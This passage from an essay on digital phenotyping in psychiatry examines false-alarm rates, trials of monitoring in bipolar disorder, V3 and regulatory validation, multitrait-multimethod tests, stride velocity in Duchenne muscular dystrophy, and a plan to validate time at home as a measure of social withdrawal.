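D'Alfonso and colleagues also answer critics who argue that location data will make disabled people look depressed. They reply that a competent clinician knows when a client can't walk and will interpret the data accordingly. This is convincing when a therapist looks at a chart before seeing a client they know well, but less so when an automated alert goes to a nurse who has never met the patient. They add that a model based on changes in movement would avoid the problem for people whose mobility has always been limited. That is true, but such a model would still mistake reduced movement after a recent injury, such as a broken leg, for a sign of depression.

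A recent study tested how well a personal baseline works for bipolar disorder. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, borrowed a method that factories use to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent days:

today's average = λ × today's value + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

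The software raises an alarm when the average moves too far from the patient's usual level. Suppose λ is 0.2 and someone who normally visits five places a day starts staying at home. The average falls to 4 on the first day, 3.2 on the second and 2.56 on the third, so a limit of 3 would trigger an alarm on the third day. A smaller λ makes the alarm less sensitive to a single odd day but slower to respond to a real change.

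Guth and colleagues applied the method to 28 patients who had 26 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes over 10,213 days. The time patients spent at each place best distinguished episodes from periods when they were well, while the number of different places they visited was not significantly associated with episodes. No measure reached both 70 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity. *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse* had a similar result with 29 patients, probably including many of the same people. Several phone measures and sleep reports were associated with the week before an episode, but none was a robust predictor.

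Even with a reliable baseline, the clinic would still need to ask the patient why a week was unusual. Huckvale and colleagues cite evidence that adding people's reports of their mood substantially improves predictions of depression.

### Actionable is not the same as valid

A result is clinically actionable if a clinician or patient can tell from it what to do differently and can expect a benefit from doing so. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the study of 102 people, quotes one developer as saying of data shown to patients, "It shouldn't be a mystery what to do with it." Another developer had noticed that doctors ask for high accuracy but tend to adopt tools that save them time, even when the tools do slightly worse than a person.

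A score can be actionable, valid, both or neither:

- Valid and actionable: Huckvale and colleagues describe a phone that uses its speaker and microphone as sonar to detect abnormal breathing after someone takes an opioid. If the reading is right, a first responder can give naloxone, a drug that reliably treats an overdose when it arrives in time.
- Valid but useless: a watch correctly records that a woman with insomnia slept for five hours. She knew that already, has told her doctor, and starts treatment on Monday.
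- Useful though mislabelled: a "depression alert" responds to long periods at home. The nurse who phones finds a man who isn't depressed but has hurt his hip and can't get to the shops, and she arranges help.
- Neither: a program computes a score for suicidal thoughts from the sound of someone's voice, without evidence that the two are related. A clinician would have no reason to act on a high score and could not safely take comfort from a low one.

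The overdose example shows that the claim about context is too broad. A first responder doesn't need to know what slow breathing means to the person who has collapsed. Personal meaning matters when one behaviour has several likely causes that call for different responses, as with the student's quiet week. This is common in mental health care, the subject of most of the interviews.

The man with the injured hip got help because the nurse asked an open question, but the alert's label still mattered. If she had trusted it and arranged for a higher dose of an antidepressant, the alert could have harmed him. The clinic would also draw the wrong conclusion about the alert if it recorded his case as a success in detecting depression.

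### How many alarms would be true?

The clinicians Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed worried that software would miss some patients who were getting worse and produce too many false alarms about others. A simple calculation suggests they are right to worry about false alarms.

Suppose a system checks every patient once a week for signs that a relapse is beginning, with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity. If relapses begin in 2 percent of weeks, 1,000 patient-weeks will include 20 relapses. The system catches 16 and misses four. It also raises a false alarm in 196 of the other 980 weeks, so only 16 of its 212 alarms are true, or about 1 in 13.

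The 2 percent figure equals about one relapse per patient per year. Patients in the study by Guth and colleagues had slightly more, with 46 episodes in about 1,459 weeks, or 3 percent. Relapses are rarer in psychosis. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* reports that half of people relapse within three years of a first episode, or in about 0.4 percent of weeks. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to all three rates.

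| Weeks in which a relapse begins | Relapses caught per 1,000 patient-weeks | Relapses missed | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 199 | 1 in 63 |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 196 | 1 in 13 |
| 3% | 24 | 6 | 194 | 1 in 9 |

At the 2 percent rate, a clinic with 100 patients would receive about 21 alarms a week. A nurse who spent 15 minutes on each would need more than five hours a week. The average patient would set off ten false alarms a year, and both patient and nurse might start to ignore them.

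Better sensitivity would barely help. Even if the system caught every relapse, only 1 alarm in 11 would be true, because weeks without a relapse are far more common and produce nearly all the alarms. For half the alarms to be true, specificity would have to rise from 80 to 98.4 percent.

In the studies of bipolar disorder described above, the systems did not reach even 80 percent on both measures. If a system had just met the 70 percent thresholds that Guth and colleagues set, only about 1 in 15 of its alarms would have been true at their patients' rate of relapse. Evidence is even scarcer for psychosis. *A systematic review of passive data for remote monitoring in psychosis* covers 203 studies, only two of which developed models to predict the risk of relapse in the following week.

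The date of a relapse can also be uncertain. Guth and colleagues point out that when researchers ask patients about the past three months, a three-day error in an episode's start date can make it impossible to tell whether an alarm predicted the episode or merely confirmed it. Their data came from a project designed to date episodes to the day.

A mostly false alarm can still be worth acting on. An alarm from the 2 percent example raises the probability of a relapse from 2 to 7.5 percent, while silence lowers it to 0.5 percent. Whether the clinic should respond depends on the costs and benefits:

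respond if P(relapse | alarm) × benefit of catching a relapse > P(no relapse | alarm) × cost of a false alarm

With 16 true alarms and 196 false ones, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a relapse is more than 12 times the harm of responding to a false alarm. A friendly text message would easily meet that condition, but a change of medication with serious side effects might not.

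The clinic could also follow each alarm with a short question. Suppose the answers identify relapses with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and their errors are independent of the sensors' errors. Of the 212 patients who set off an alarm, about 33 would give a worrying answer, and 13 of these would be relapsing. The share of true alarms would rise from 7.5 to 40 percent, but the clinic would miss seven relapses instead of four.

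Asking everyone the same question every week, without sensors, would catch 16 relapses and produce 98 false alarms. The combined system would produce only 20 false alarms and ask 212 questions instead of 1,000, but it would miss three more relapses. Asking fewer questions would be a benefit, since *Evaluating Wearable Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis* identifies the burden of repeated questionnaires as a drawback of active monitoring. However, the sensors and the question would probably make some of the same errors, because an event such as an exam can both reduce a student's movement and worsen her answer. The question would therefore remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

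### Trials of feedback to patients and clinics

A trial can test whether patients do better when someone receives the data. Most trials so far concern bipolar disorder, and several come from one group in Copenhagen. In its MONARCA trials, patients used their phones every day to record mood, sleep, medication and other aspects of their health. A nurse reviewed the data and contacted patients who seemed to be getting worse.

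The first trial, MONARCA I, lasted six months. *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability* reports that it included 78 patients and that the control group had a smartphone without the monitoring system. The monitored patients had fewer manic symptoms but more sustained depressive ones, according to the summary of the results in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues, 2014).

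MONARCA II followed 129 patients for nine months and added data on phone use, social activity, steps and location. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect on depressive or manic symptoms. Patients with the system reported better quality of life and less stress than those on standard treatment. In further analyses, patients with the system had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones.

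Perhaps daily monitoring reminded patients of their low moods, as some people with bipolar disorder say it does. But a third trial doesn't fit the pattern. *Reducing the rate of psychiatric re-admissions in bipolar disorder* followed 98 patients after they left hospital, and the monitored patients had more manic symptoms than the control group but less stress and rumination. This result is hard to interpret because 53 percent of the control group and 22 percent of the monitored group dropped out. The lower stress is more consistent, but patients knew whether they were being monitored, and it could reflect the reassurance of having a nurse keep watch.

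Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions*, combined eight trials, including these, with 1,230 people in total. Effects are in standard deviations, and negative values mean fewer symptoms in the monitored group. In bipolar disorder, the effect was −0.16 for mania (95 percent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.01) and −0.08 for depression (−0.31 to 0.15). In people with depression alone, it was −0.25 after a year, but this borderline result came from only two comparisons. They found no evidence that monitoring reduces relapses or readmissions, mainly because few trials had examined these outcomes.

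None of these trials isolates the effect of sensors. The Copenhagen systems combined passive data with daily self-reports and contact from a nurse, and the other two bipolar trials in the review used only self-reports. A positive result could have come from the nurse. A null result doesn't prove that the sensor data were worthless, because the nurse may have been unable to help or the clinics' standard treatment may already have been good.

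The group's latest trial, SmartBipolar, tested the clinical feedback separately. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues (2026) divided 201 patients, most of whom had been ill for many years, into three groups. One received monitoring, elements of cognitive behavioural therapy and feedback from clinicians, another received the same without the feedback, and the last received only mood monitoring. After six months the groups did not differ in mood instability (estimated difference 0, confidence interval −0.16 to 0.16). Because every group used monitoring, the trial tested feedback and therapy but not whether sensors help.

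A German trial has the right design for that question. It tests whether patients stay well for longer if their psychiatrists receive automated feedback about changes in communication and activity (Mühlbauer, Bauer and colleagues, 2018, *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD)*). Phones collect the same data from both groups, but only one group's psychiatrists see the results, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the feedback. The trial follows patients for 18 months, and a clinical research directory lists it as completed (Tundra Space, *Smartphone-based Ambulatory Assessment of Early Warning Signs*). Guth and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the trial, wrote in 2026 that digital phenotyping had yet to have a meaningful effect on the course of bipolar disorder.

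The PerMA trial used data to choose a treatment rather than to raise an alarm. *Treating the Person, Not the Population* (Nan and Mishra, 2026) reports that people with depression wore a smartwatch and answered brief daily surveys. A separate model for each person then estimated whether sleep, exercise, diet or social contact most influenced their mood, and the person received a plan for changing that factor. Nan and Mishra say the plans "nearly doubled standard remission rates".

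That is an encouraging result for a pilot study, but a comparison with standard rates can't establish that choosing a target for each person caused the improvement. People who volunteer to wear a watch and change their habits may recover more often anyway. The surveys may also have supplied most of the useful information, since a watch can't record what someone ate. A larger trial could randomly give some participants a plan for the area the model ranked highest and others an equally detailed plan for a different area. It could also use a second model to choose targets from the surveys alone, to measure what the watch adds.

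The obvious alternative is to ask patients directly. *EMPOWER*, a trial with 73 people with schizophrenia, combined an app for reporting early warning signs with peer support and clinical assessment. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* reports that this combination reduced fear of relapse by about half a standard deviation compared with standard treatment. That is a worthwhile benefit, but it doesn't show that patients relapsed less often, and here too the app was only one part of the help they received.

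### When the score and the patient disagree

Suppose the software raises an alarm, the student's clinic phones her, and she says she is fine. Whether the clinician should trust her account or the software's output depends on where the two differ. If she says she walked to the library every day but her phone recorded no movement, step counts from a watch could show which is right. If she says she feels calm, a stress score is no reason to doubt her. Neither she nor the software can be certain whether she is about to relapse, because that is a prediction.

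Deciding when to act on a signal is especially difficult in mania because a patient may feel better than ever. Her description of her mood is accurate, but it isn't evidence that she is well. D'Alfonso and colleagues suggest that a sharp fall in sleep and a burst of social media posts could alert a clinician to symptoms the patient hadn't thought to mention. They also argue that some first-person statements partly constitute a condition, so an expression of hopelessness is part of depression and not just a sign of it. But they don't treat a patient's interpretation of her own state as decisive.

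Some interviewed scholars wanted patients' accounts to "stand on equal footing" with algorithmic outputs. They feared epistemic injustice, meaning that a patient's account would get less credit than it deserves because a machine appears more objective. Caregivers wanted a parent's instinct to count for at least as much as sensor data. Always ranking one source above the others wouldn't work well, though, because parents can be wrong and teenagers may disagree with them.

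A more serious response should require stronger evidence. An alarm justifies phoning the patient, but not overruling her if she says she is well. If only 1 alarm in 13 is true and every patient who set one off said they were fine, a clinician who always believed the software would be wrong 12 times out of 13. Several interviewees worried that inaccurate data could lead to someone being detained against their will, and with this many false alarms, an alarm alone should never be grounds for that.

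Respondents warned that clinicians may accept a computer's suggestion uncritically (automation bias) or notice only data that fit what they already believe (confirmation bias). Monitored patients may also hold information back because they feel watched, or get worse at describing how they feel because they expect the device to do it for them. Either change would make it harder for clinicians to check an alarm by talking with the patient.

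### Personalized road maps

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that patients, caregivers and clinicians agree on a "personalized road map" before monitoring begins. It would specify which data the system collects, when and how people see the results, which combinations of signals lead to action, and what happens when a patient disagrees with the score.

Under a road map for the student, the clinic might monitor her sleep, movement and messages, and the app might ask whether anything has happened if all three change for five days. She can enter exams and holidays in advance, and if she reports one and says she feels well, nobody calls. If she says her mood is low, or doesn't answer for two days, a nurse phones her and then her sister, whom she has already given the clinic permission to contact. The nurse also has another way to reach her in case her phone is broken.

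There is some evidence for choosing signals with the patient. Huckvale and colleagues note that subtle symptoms can appear up to four weeks before a bipolar relapse but differ greatly between patients. They also cite evidence that when patients learn to monitor their own early warning signs, they go longer before a recurrence and spend less time in hospital. A patient who knows that she stops texting before her mood falls can tell the clinic on the first day, whereas an algorithm might need data from several relapses to detect the pattern.

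But personal thresholds are hard to check. If a patient relapses about once a year, it would take a decade to record ten relapses, and even those would give only a rough estimate of how many her plan detects. Her phone, job and medication would probably change in that time. A developer interviewed by Guhan and colleagues also warned that too much customization could introduce bias and make a system less reliable. A clinic could reduce the problem by letting patients choose from a few shared rules and pooling the results across patients.

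Road maps have yet to be tested. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues derived the idea from the interviews and earlier research, and they call for studies of which combinations of data, feedback and support work for which patients. One trial could give every patient the same sensors and randomly assign half of them to draw up a road map with their clinician. If road maps supply the missing context, the clinic should make fewer calls to those patients prompted by exams, holidays or broken phones, without missing more of their relapses.

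## What evidence would establish construct validity?

A monitoring system can help patients even if its score has the wrong name, as the alert did for the man with the injured hip. A trial of monitoring therefore can't settle what the score measures. The best-known procedure for evaluating digital measures is V3, from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), an organisation that promotes standards for digital measurement in health care. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, divided the work into three stages:

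1. Verification: engineers test the sensor on a bench before anyone wears it. They might put an accelerometer on a shaking table whose acceleration they know, and check that its readings stay within a limit they set beforehand.
2. Analytical validation: volunteers wear the device while researchers compare the computed feature with a reference measure. For sleep, the reference is polysomnography. For steps, it is usually a person counting.
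3. Clinical validation: clinical researchers test whether the feature identifies, measures or predicts a meaningful state or experience in a stated context of use. They generally compare people who have the condition with people who don't.

In *V3+ extends the V3 framework to ensure user-centricity and scalability*, Bakker, Barge and colleagues (2025) added usability validation, which tests whether people can operate the device as intended. They describe a Parkinson's study that lost tremor data from half its participants because smartwatch permissions were accidentally turned off. Medicines regulators in the United States and Europe have cited the framework, according to *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation*.

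A score can pass all four tests without measuring what its name claims. Suppose a company sells hours spent at home as a "depression score". Its engineers verify the phone's position readings, the hours match volunteers' diaries, and patients find the app easy to use. The company compares 100 patients with 100 healthy people and finds that the patients spend much more time at home. But if far more of the healthy people work full time, as in the Finnish study, the score may only detect whether someone has a job.

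The gap is in the clinical stage, which Goldsack and colleagues say aims to evaluate the association between a measurement and a clinical condition. One of their examples is whether heart rate variability can identify autism in eight-year-olds. Even if it could, nobody would call it a measure of autism. People more readily call something associated with depression a measure of it. The same paper, for example, mentions combining heart rate, its variability and sleep into "a composite measure of depression".

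Some measures are so new that no accepted reference exists for the analytical stage. For these, Goldsack and colleagues want stronger clinical evidence, but that evidence is again mainly a reproducible association with an outcome. V3's clinical stage includes checks on content validity and systematic bias, and teams are free to do more. But a team can complete every stage without comparing its score with a measure of any rival construct.

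### What regulators require

In the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer claims for it. Goldsack and colleagues explain that a change in the description can move a product in or out of regulation, even if the hardware and software stay the same. A watch sold for general wellness may therefore be able to display a stress score that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never reviewed.

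The FDA expects more when a company uses a digital measure to test a drug or device. Its guidance for such trials, *Digital Health Technologies for Remote Data Acquisition in Clinical Investigations* (2023), defines validation as requiring objective evidence that the technology "appropriately assesses the clinical event or characteristic in the proposed participant population" (quoted in DiMe's *Regulatory spotlight*). The guidance gives step count and heart rate as examples, neither of which requires inferring what someone is feeling.

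In August 2026 the FDA published a white paper recommending that the amount of evidence for a digitally derived measure match its intended use. A week later Cynthia Fisher, an FDA statistician, described the weaknesses her agency keeps finding in companies' submissions. *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that one of the most common is an algorithm that has not been validated in the patients it is meant for. Companies often submit results from healthy volunteers instead, and some leave whole age groups out of the training data.

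Fisher also said companies confuse clearance of a device with validity of an endpoint, the outcome researchers use to judge a treatment in a trial. Clearance means the device measures something accurately under the conditions the FDA reviewed, but it doesn't establish that the result can show whether a drug works in other patients. She wants companies to choose a metric because patients say it matters, not because it is easy to compute. She also wants them to plan for missing data by asking whose data are missing, when and why, since some patients take the device off on their worst days.

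The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can issue a qualification opinion, which accepts a method for one stated use in drug development. The first for a digital primary endpoint was its *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023). It covers walking speed in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who are at least four years old and can still walk, in trials designed to show that a treatment is superior. Trials can use any wearable device whose accuracy and reliability are established. EMA lowered the minimum age from five after seeing that 29 four-year-olds wore the device as consistently as older children.

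### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Neither V3 nor these requirements include a way to test whether a score measures depression or anxiety. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a method for such questions, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in 1959. To build the matrix, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every score with every other.

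Suppose a team measures depression and anxiety, each with a phone sensor and with a questionnaire. These invented correlations would support both sensor scores:

| | Sensor depression | Sensor anxiety | Questionnaire depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor anxiety | 0.35 | | |
| Questionnaire depression | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Questionnaire anxiety | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The two measures of depression correlate at 0.60, and the two measures of anxiety correlate at 0.55. Both correlations are well above zero, which is convergent evidence. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits, whether measured by different methods (both 0.30) or by the same method (0.35 and 0.45), which is discriminant evidence.

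Another team might get this result:

| | Sensor depression | Sensor anxiety | Questionnaire depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor anxiety | 0.85 | | |
| Questionnaire depression | 0.25 | 0.24 | |
| Questionnaire anxiety | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The two sensor scores correlate 0.85 with each other, and each correlates barely more with its own questionnaire than with the other score's. Most of what the two scores share probably comes from the method, such as how often people carry their phones. A paper that reported only the correlation of 0.25 between the sensor depression score and the depression questionnaire would omit this evidence and could present the correlation as modest support for validity.

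A single number can summarise the difference. Put all four scores on the same scale, in standard deviations, and subtract each person's anxiety score from their depression score, once for the sensors and once for the questionnaires. The two differences correlate as follows:

correlation of differences = (sum of same-trait correlations − sum of different-trait correlations across methods) / √[(2 − 2 × correlation between sensor scores) × (2 − 2 × correlation between questionnaires)]

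For the first team, this is (1.15 − 0.60)/√(1.30 × 1.10), or 0.46, and for the second, it is (0.50 − 0.47)/√(0.30 × 0.50), or 0.08. The second team's sensor data contain almost no information about whether someone is more depressed than anxious.

Comparing traits across methods only works if the methods are independent. A model trained to predict PHQ-9 scores learns some of the questionnaire's quirks, so its agreement with the PHQ-9 is weaker convergent evidence than it appears. Depression and anxiety questionnaires also correlate more strongly with each other than almost any sensor score will correlate with either. Failing that comparison is not decisive evidence against a score, because the two conditions do occur together. For a score based on movement, physical illness would be a fairer comparison, because it also keeps people at home but is easier to tell apart from depression.

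### Tests that correlations can't replace

Even a good matrix describes only one point in time. It also can't show whether the measured behaviour matters to anyone, which interviews can. Fisher recommends asking patients whether what the device captures reflects their experience, and their answers may also reveal what it misses. DiMe's *Emerging phenotyping applications*, a guide to research on common mental health disorders, advises researchers to treat a phenotype as preliminary, and not let it influence the design of a trial, if they can't say in everyday clinical language what defines it.

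A valid score should also change when the clinical state changes. DiMe describes a 12-week trial in which Funkhouser and colleagues gave young adults with raised depression scores an app based on behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities. Larger decreases in time spent at home over the first two weeks predicted greater improvement on the PHQ-8, but changes in the other five behaviours tracked (walking, stationary time, time in bed, bedtime and waking time) did not.

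DiMe treats this as a hypothesis from one small analysis. Behavioural activation often encourages people to leave the house, so a fall in time at home could mean that they were less withdrawn or that they were following instructions. A treatment that gives no advice about going out would provide a cleaner test. It would also help to check that the score holds steady when something changes the behaviour but not the state, such as a new rule requiring everyone to work from the office.

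The score should mean the same thing in different groups. For a simple feature, the relation might be:

hours at home = a + b × withdrawal

Suppose daily hours at home equal *a* + *b* × withdrawal, where withdrawal runs from 0 to 10. Let *b* be 0.5 for everyone, but let *a* be 12 for office workers and 18 for people who work from home. The most withdrawn office worker then spends 17 hours a day at home, while a home worker who isn't withdrawn at all spends 18. Comparing their hours would wrongly suggest that the home worker is more withdrawn. Comparing each person with their own past would still work, because one extra point of withdrawal adds half an hour in both groups. If *b* also differed between the groups, the same change in hours would reflect a different change in withdrawal in each group.

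Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* for each group and each type of phone, provided they have a reference measure that is fair to all of them. They also have to repeat some of the work when the software changes. Goldsack and colleagues say that a new algorithm requires new analytical validation, though the team can use stored sensor data for this if the hardware is the same. *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures* counts even an existing measure as novel when someone applies it to a new population or setting.

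Time scale is another common cause of failure. In *Validating Biobehavioral Technologies for Use in Clinical Psychiatry*, Cohen, Cox and colleagues (2021) borrow the engineering term "resolution" for how finely a measure can detect and quantify changes in a signal. Temporal resolution concerns time, from seconds to years. Spatial resolution concerns the setting, including who else is present. Spectral resolution concerns the components of a state, such as the different kinds of suicidal thought.

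In an earlier study by the same group, people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers recorded their speech on a phone over a week. The voice features had poor consistency, with reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.48. Many of these rose above 0.50 when the researchers accounted for context, such as whether the speaker was with other people, so part of the apparent random error was a real difference between situations.

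Cohen and colleagues used voice features from 124 psychiatric patients, recorded over 5 to 14 phone sessions and in a clinical interview, to predict self-injurious thoughts and behaviours. Accuracy reached about 87 percent, but the model worked on new data only when the voice recordings and the reports of self-injury covered matching periods. A questionnaire about the past two weeks is a poor reference for a minute of speech, and agreement over two weeks is weak evidence that an alert will be correct on a given night.

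Developers can also use resolution as an excuse when a score fails, trying other time scales until one works. Preregistering the time scale, along with the direction and size of the expected result, prevents this. Davidson recommends preregistering digital phenotyping studies and notes that researchers often model more than 100 variables at once. If 100 variables unrelated to depression were each tested at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five would be statistically significant by chance.

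Other researchers also need to know what the software does. Manufacturers often withhold the sensor's readings to save storage and battery power or to protect a proprietary algorithm, so nobody else can verify them. At a minimum, a company could publish how it calculates the score, number each version and keep one version unchanged throughout a study. Researchers could then look for errors, as they can in the voice and router systems.

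### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease, mostly affecting boys, that weakens the muscles until patients can no longer walk. Drug trials have usually measured how far patients can walk along a clinic corridor in six minutes. A child may do badly on this test because he is tired from the journey, unwell or not in the mood.

Stride velocity 95th centile is the speed that 95 percent of a person's strides fall below, based on an ankle sensor that measures every stride in daily life. If a boy takes 4,000 strides, the fastest 200 exceed it. EMA first accepted the measure in its *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019), and asked for more patients and longer follow-up before it would consider a primary endpoint. The table gives the main evidence behind the 2023 decision.

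| Question | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sensor detect strides and their speed? | 8 healthy people in a motion-capture room | 98.7% of strides detected; average error in fast walking 0.01 cm/s |
| Does it agree with a physiotherapist's measurement? | 23 patients, 31 six-minute walks | Average difference of 0.75 m in 308 m |
| Is it stable from one month to the next? | 52 patients | Reliability of 0.97 |
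| Does it distinguish patients from healthy children? | 125 patients, 66 controls | Median of 1.56 against 2.71 m/s |
| Does it agree with three clinic tests of movement? | 107 patients | Correlations of 0.63 to 0.66, ignoring sign |
| Does it fall as the disease advances? | 81 patients at 3 months, 28 at 12 months | Median change of −0.04, then −0.20 m/s |
| Does it rise with treatment? | 11 patients starting steroids | Median change of +0.09 m/s at 3 months, +0.21 at 6 months |

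No mental health score in this field has been tested as stride velocity has, with the sensor, the feature, the disease and the effect of treatment each tested in turn. In *Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals*, Rabbia, Guridi Ormazabal and colleagues (2024) compared this measure with the six-minute walk and another standard test, and found that it showed decline sooner than either. Several of these researchers worked for Roche or for Sysnav, which makes the device. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* notes that results have been similar in independent groups of patients.

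The EMA's committee still had serious doubts about stride velocity. In the applicant's survey of 549 patients or caregivers and 52 health professionals, respondents cared about speed, but they cared more about climbing stairs, avoiding falls, getting in and out of a chair or bed unaided, and being able to walk at all. Patients who walked faster than others did better on the clinic tests, but the committee found that changes in stride velocity correlated poorly with changes in test results, even after a year. Depression studies have the same problem when a between-person association doesn't carry over to changes within a person.

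The committee was least convinced by the proposal that a change of 0.10 to 0.20 m/s is meaningful to patients. One test used clinicians' ratings of 12 patients, three of whom had worsened. On average, those three lost only 0.07 m/s more than patients rated as stable.

The sensor's standard error of measurement is 0.07 m/s, which makes small changes hard to interpret. A change between two recordings includes the error from both, so a single patient's speed would have to change by 1.96 × √2 × 0.07, or 0.19 m/s, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The median patient took about a year to lose that much. A trial can detect smaller changes by averaging over many patients, but a doctor who measured a drop of 0.10 m/s in one boy couldn't be confident that he had slowed down. *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification* (2024), a published account of the data, nevertheless describes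 0.10 to 0.20 m/s as clinically meaningful without mentioning the committee's objection in its summary.

The EMA accepted stride velocity mainly because it correlates with the six-minute walk and is more sensitive to decline. The correlation is 0.66, so the two measures share about 43 percent of their variance, which is modest for measures meant to be interchangeable. The agency requires supporting results from established tests as secondary endpoints, as it already did for the six-minute walk, so a drug that improves only stride velocity does not meet its standard.

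To support construct validity, the applicant compared groups and correlated the measure with similar tests, but did not test it against a rival construct. This omission matters less than it would for a depression score, because the measure is named after what the sensor records. An observer can check it by timing a stride, but has no such way to check a mood. Doctors also know how the disease slows patients down and expect them to get worse, so they know which way the score should move. Depression has no such fixed course, and a depressed person may slow down, become restless or do neither. The EMA raised doubts only when the claim went beyond speed to whether moving faster improves a patient's life.

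### Mindstrong's typing tests

Mindstrong Health, where Insel worked when he made his case for digital phenotyping, took on a harder problem. It used patterns in people's taps, scrolls and keystrokes as "digital biomarkers" of cognition and mental health, without needing to read what they wrote.

Huckvale and colleagues point out that people in a first episode of depression find it harder to produce words on demand, so it makes sense to look for signs of this in their typing. Cognitive tests in a clinic take time, and a phone that could replace them would help clinicians follow patients between visits.

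The company's main published evidence was a 2018 study by its founder, Paul Dagum. It compared seven days of phone use by 27 people aged 18 to 34 with their results on standard neuropsychological tests. Predictions based on patterns of touchscreen use correlated highly with scores for working memory, memory, executive function, language and intelligence. Dagum described the results as preliminary.

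The reference measures were well chosen because they tested cognition directly instead of relying on a symptom questionnaire. But 27 people are very few for choosing among many features, and strong correlations with each test don't show that the phone measured five separate abilities. Testing that requires comparing all 25 correlations between the five typing scores and the five ability tests. Each typing score should correlate most strongly with the test of the same ability. Otherwise, all five scores might reflect general speed or familiarity with phones. A study of healthy young adults also can't show whether changes in typing predict a psychiatric relapse, which was the use that mattered most to Mindstrong's patients.

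Davidson thought the approach had great potential but that it was too early to base predictions about treatment on it, because researchers didn't yet understand how touchscreen behaviour relates to life away from the phone. Mindstrong later concentrated on providing care and closed in 2023, when SonderMind, another mental health company, acquired its technology. The closure left the central claim without the large independent studies it needed, but it isn't evidence that typing reveals nothing about cognition, since companies fail for many reasons.

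### A plan for one modest claim

According to DiMe, most digital phenotyping studies of common mental health disorders are small and exploratory. It advises researchers to begin with the decision their measures should inform, then choose the measures and the period they will cover. Researchers could start with the modest claim that time at home measures social withdrawal in adults treated for depression. A therapist would use time at home to notice when a patient has become more withdrawn than usual and raise this at the next session.

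The team first has to define social withdrawal, which here means a fall in voluntary contact with other people, in person or at a distance, compared with the patient's usual level. Time at home means waking hours spent at home per week, excluding paid working hours, which patients enter in advance. The PHQ-9 can't serve as the main reference because it has no question about seeing other people, so a correlation with it, whether weak or strong, wouldn't settle the claim.

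Patients record each evening who they had contact with, for how long, and whether they avoided anyone or turned down an invitation. Some also nominate a friend or relative to complete a short weekly report. This second source helps because self-reports of social contact are imperfect.

The main study follows 400 patients for 12 weeks, including at least 100 who work from home, 100 who care for a relative and 100 who have limited mobility. Before it starts, the team publishes its code, its rules for missing data and a description of the results that would count against the claim. The thresholds below are judgements, and another team might reasonably choose different ones, as long as it did so in advance.

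| Question | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the idea fit patients' experience? | Interviews with 30 patients about what they do when they withdraw | Most withdraw in ways that don't keep them at home |
| Is time at home accurate? | 50 patients wear a tag that registers a beacon in their home for two weeks | Average error above one hour a day, on either type of phone |
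| Does it follow withdrawal? | Weekly time at home against the evening diary | Within-person correlation below 0.40 |
| Does it follow withdrawal in particular? | Diary ratings of physical illness and low mood in the same weeks | Either correlates with time at home as strongly as withdrawal does |
| Does it work for different people? | Separate estimates for each group and phone type | In any group, an equal rise in withdrawal adds less than half as much time at home as in the others |
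| Does it respond to recovery? | Patients starting a drug treatment, with no advice about going out | Time at home falls as much in patients whose social contact hasn't recovered as in those whose contact has |
| Does it hold elsewhere? | The same software at another clinic, in another season | Within-person correlation again below 0.40 |

The correlation should be at least 0.40 because the claim is that the feature measures withdrawal, and a weaker result would show only that the two are related. This may look demanding in a field where time at home correlates about 0.10 with depressive symptoms. If the diary has a reliability of 0.7 and weekly time at home has a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.40 implies a true correlation of 0.53. Even then, the two would share only about 29 percent of their variance, so the therapist would still need to ask the patient what happened.

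The claim is most likely to fail the comparison with physical illness. The team can examine this comparison more closely with a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which time at home is the phone measure of withdrawal, daily steps are the phone measure of illness, and the diary measures both. If the difference between the two phone measures has a near-zero correlation with the difference between the two diary measures, the phone can't distinguish a week of avoiding friends from a week of flu.

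The team should start with the interviews and the two-week accuracy check, which require few resources, and stop if either goes badly. During the main study, it should report hours without data separately from time at home. If it later finds that the feature works better over a month than over a week, it should test that new claim in new patients.

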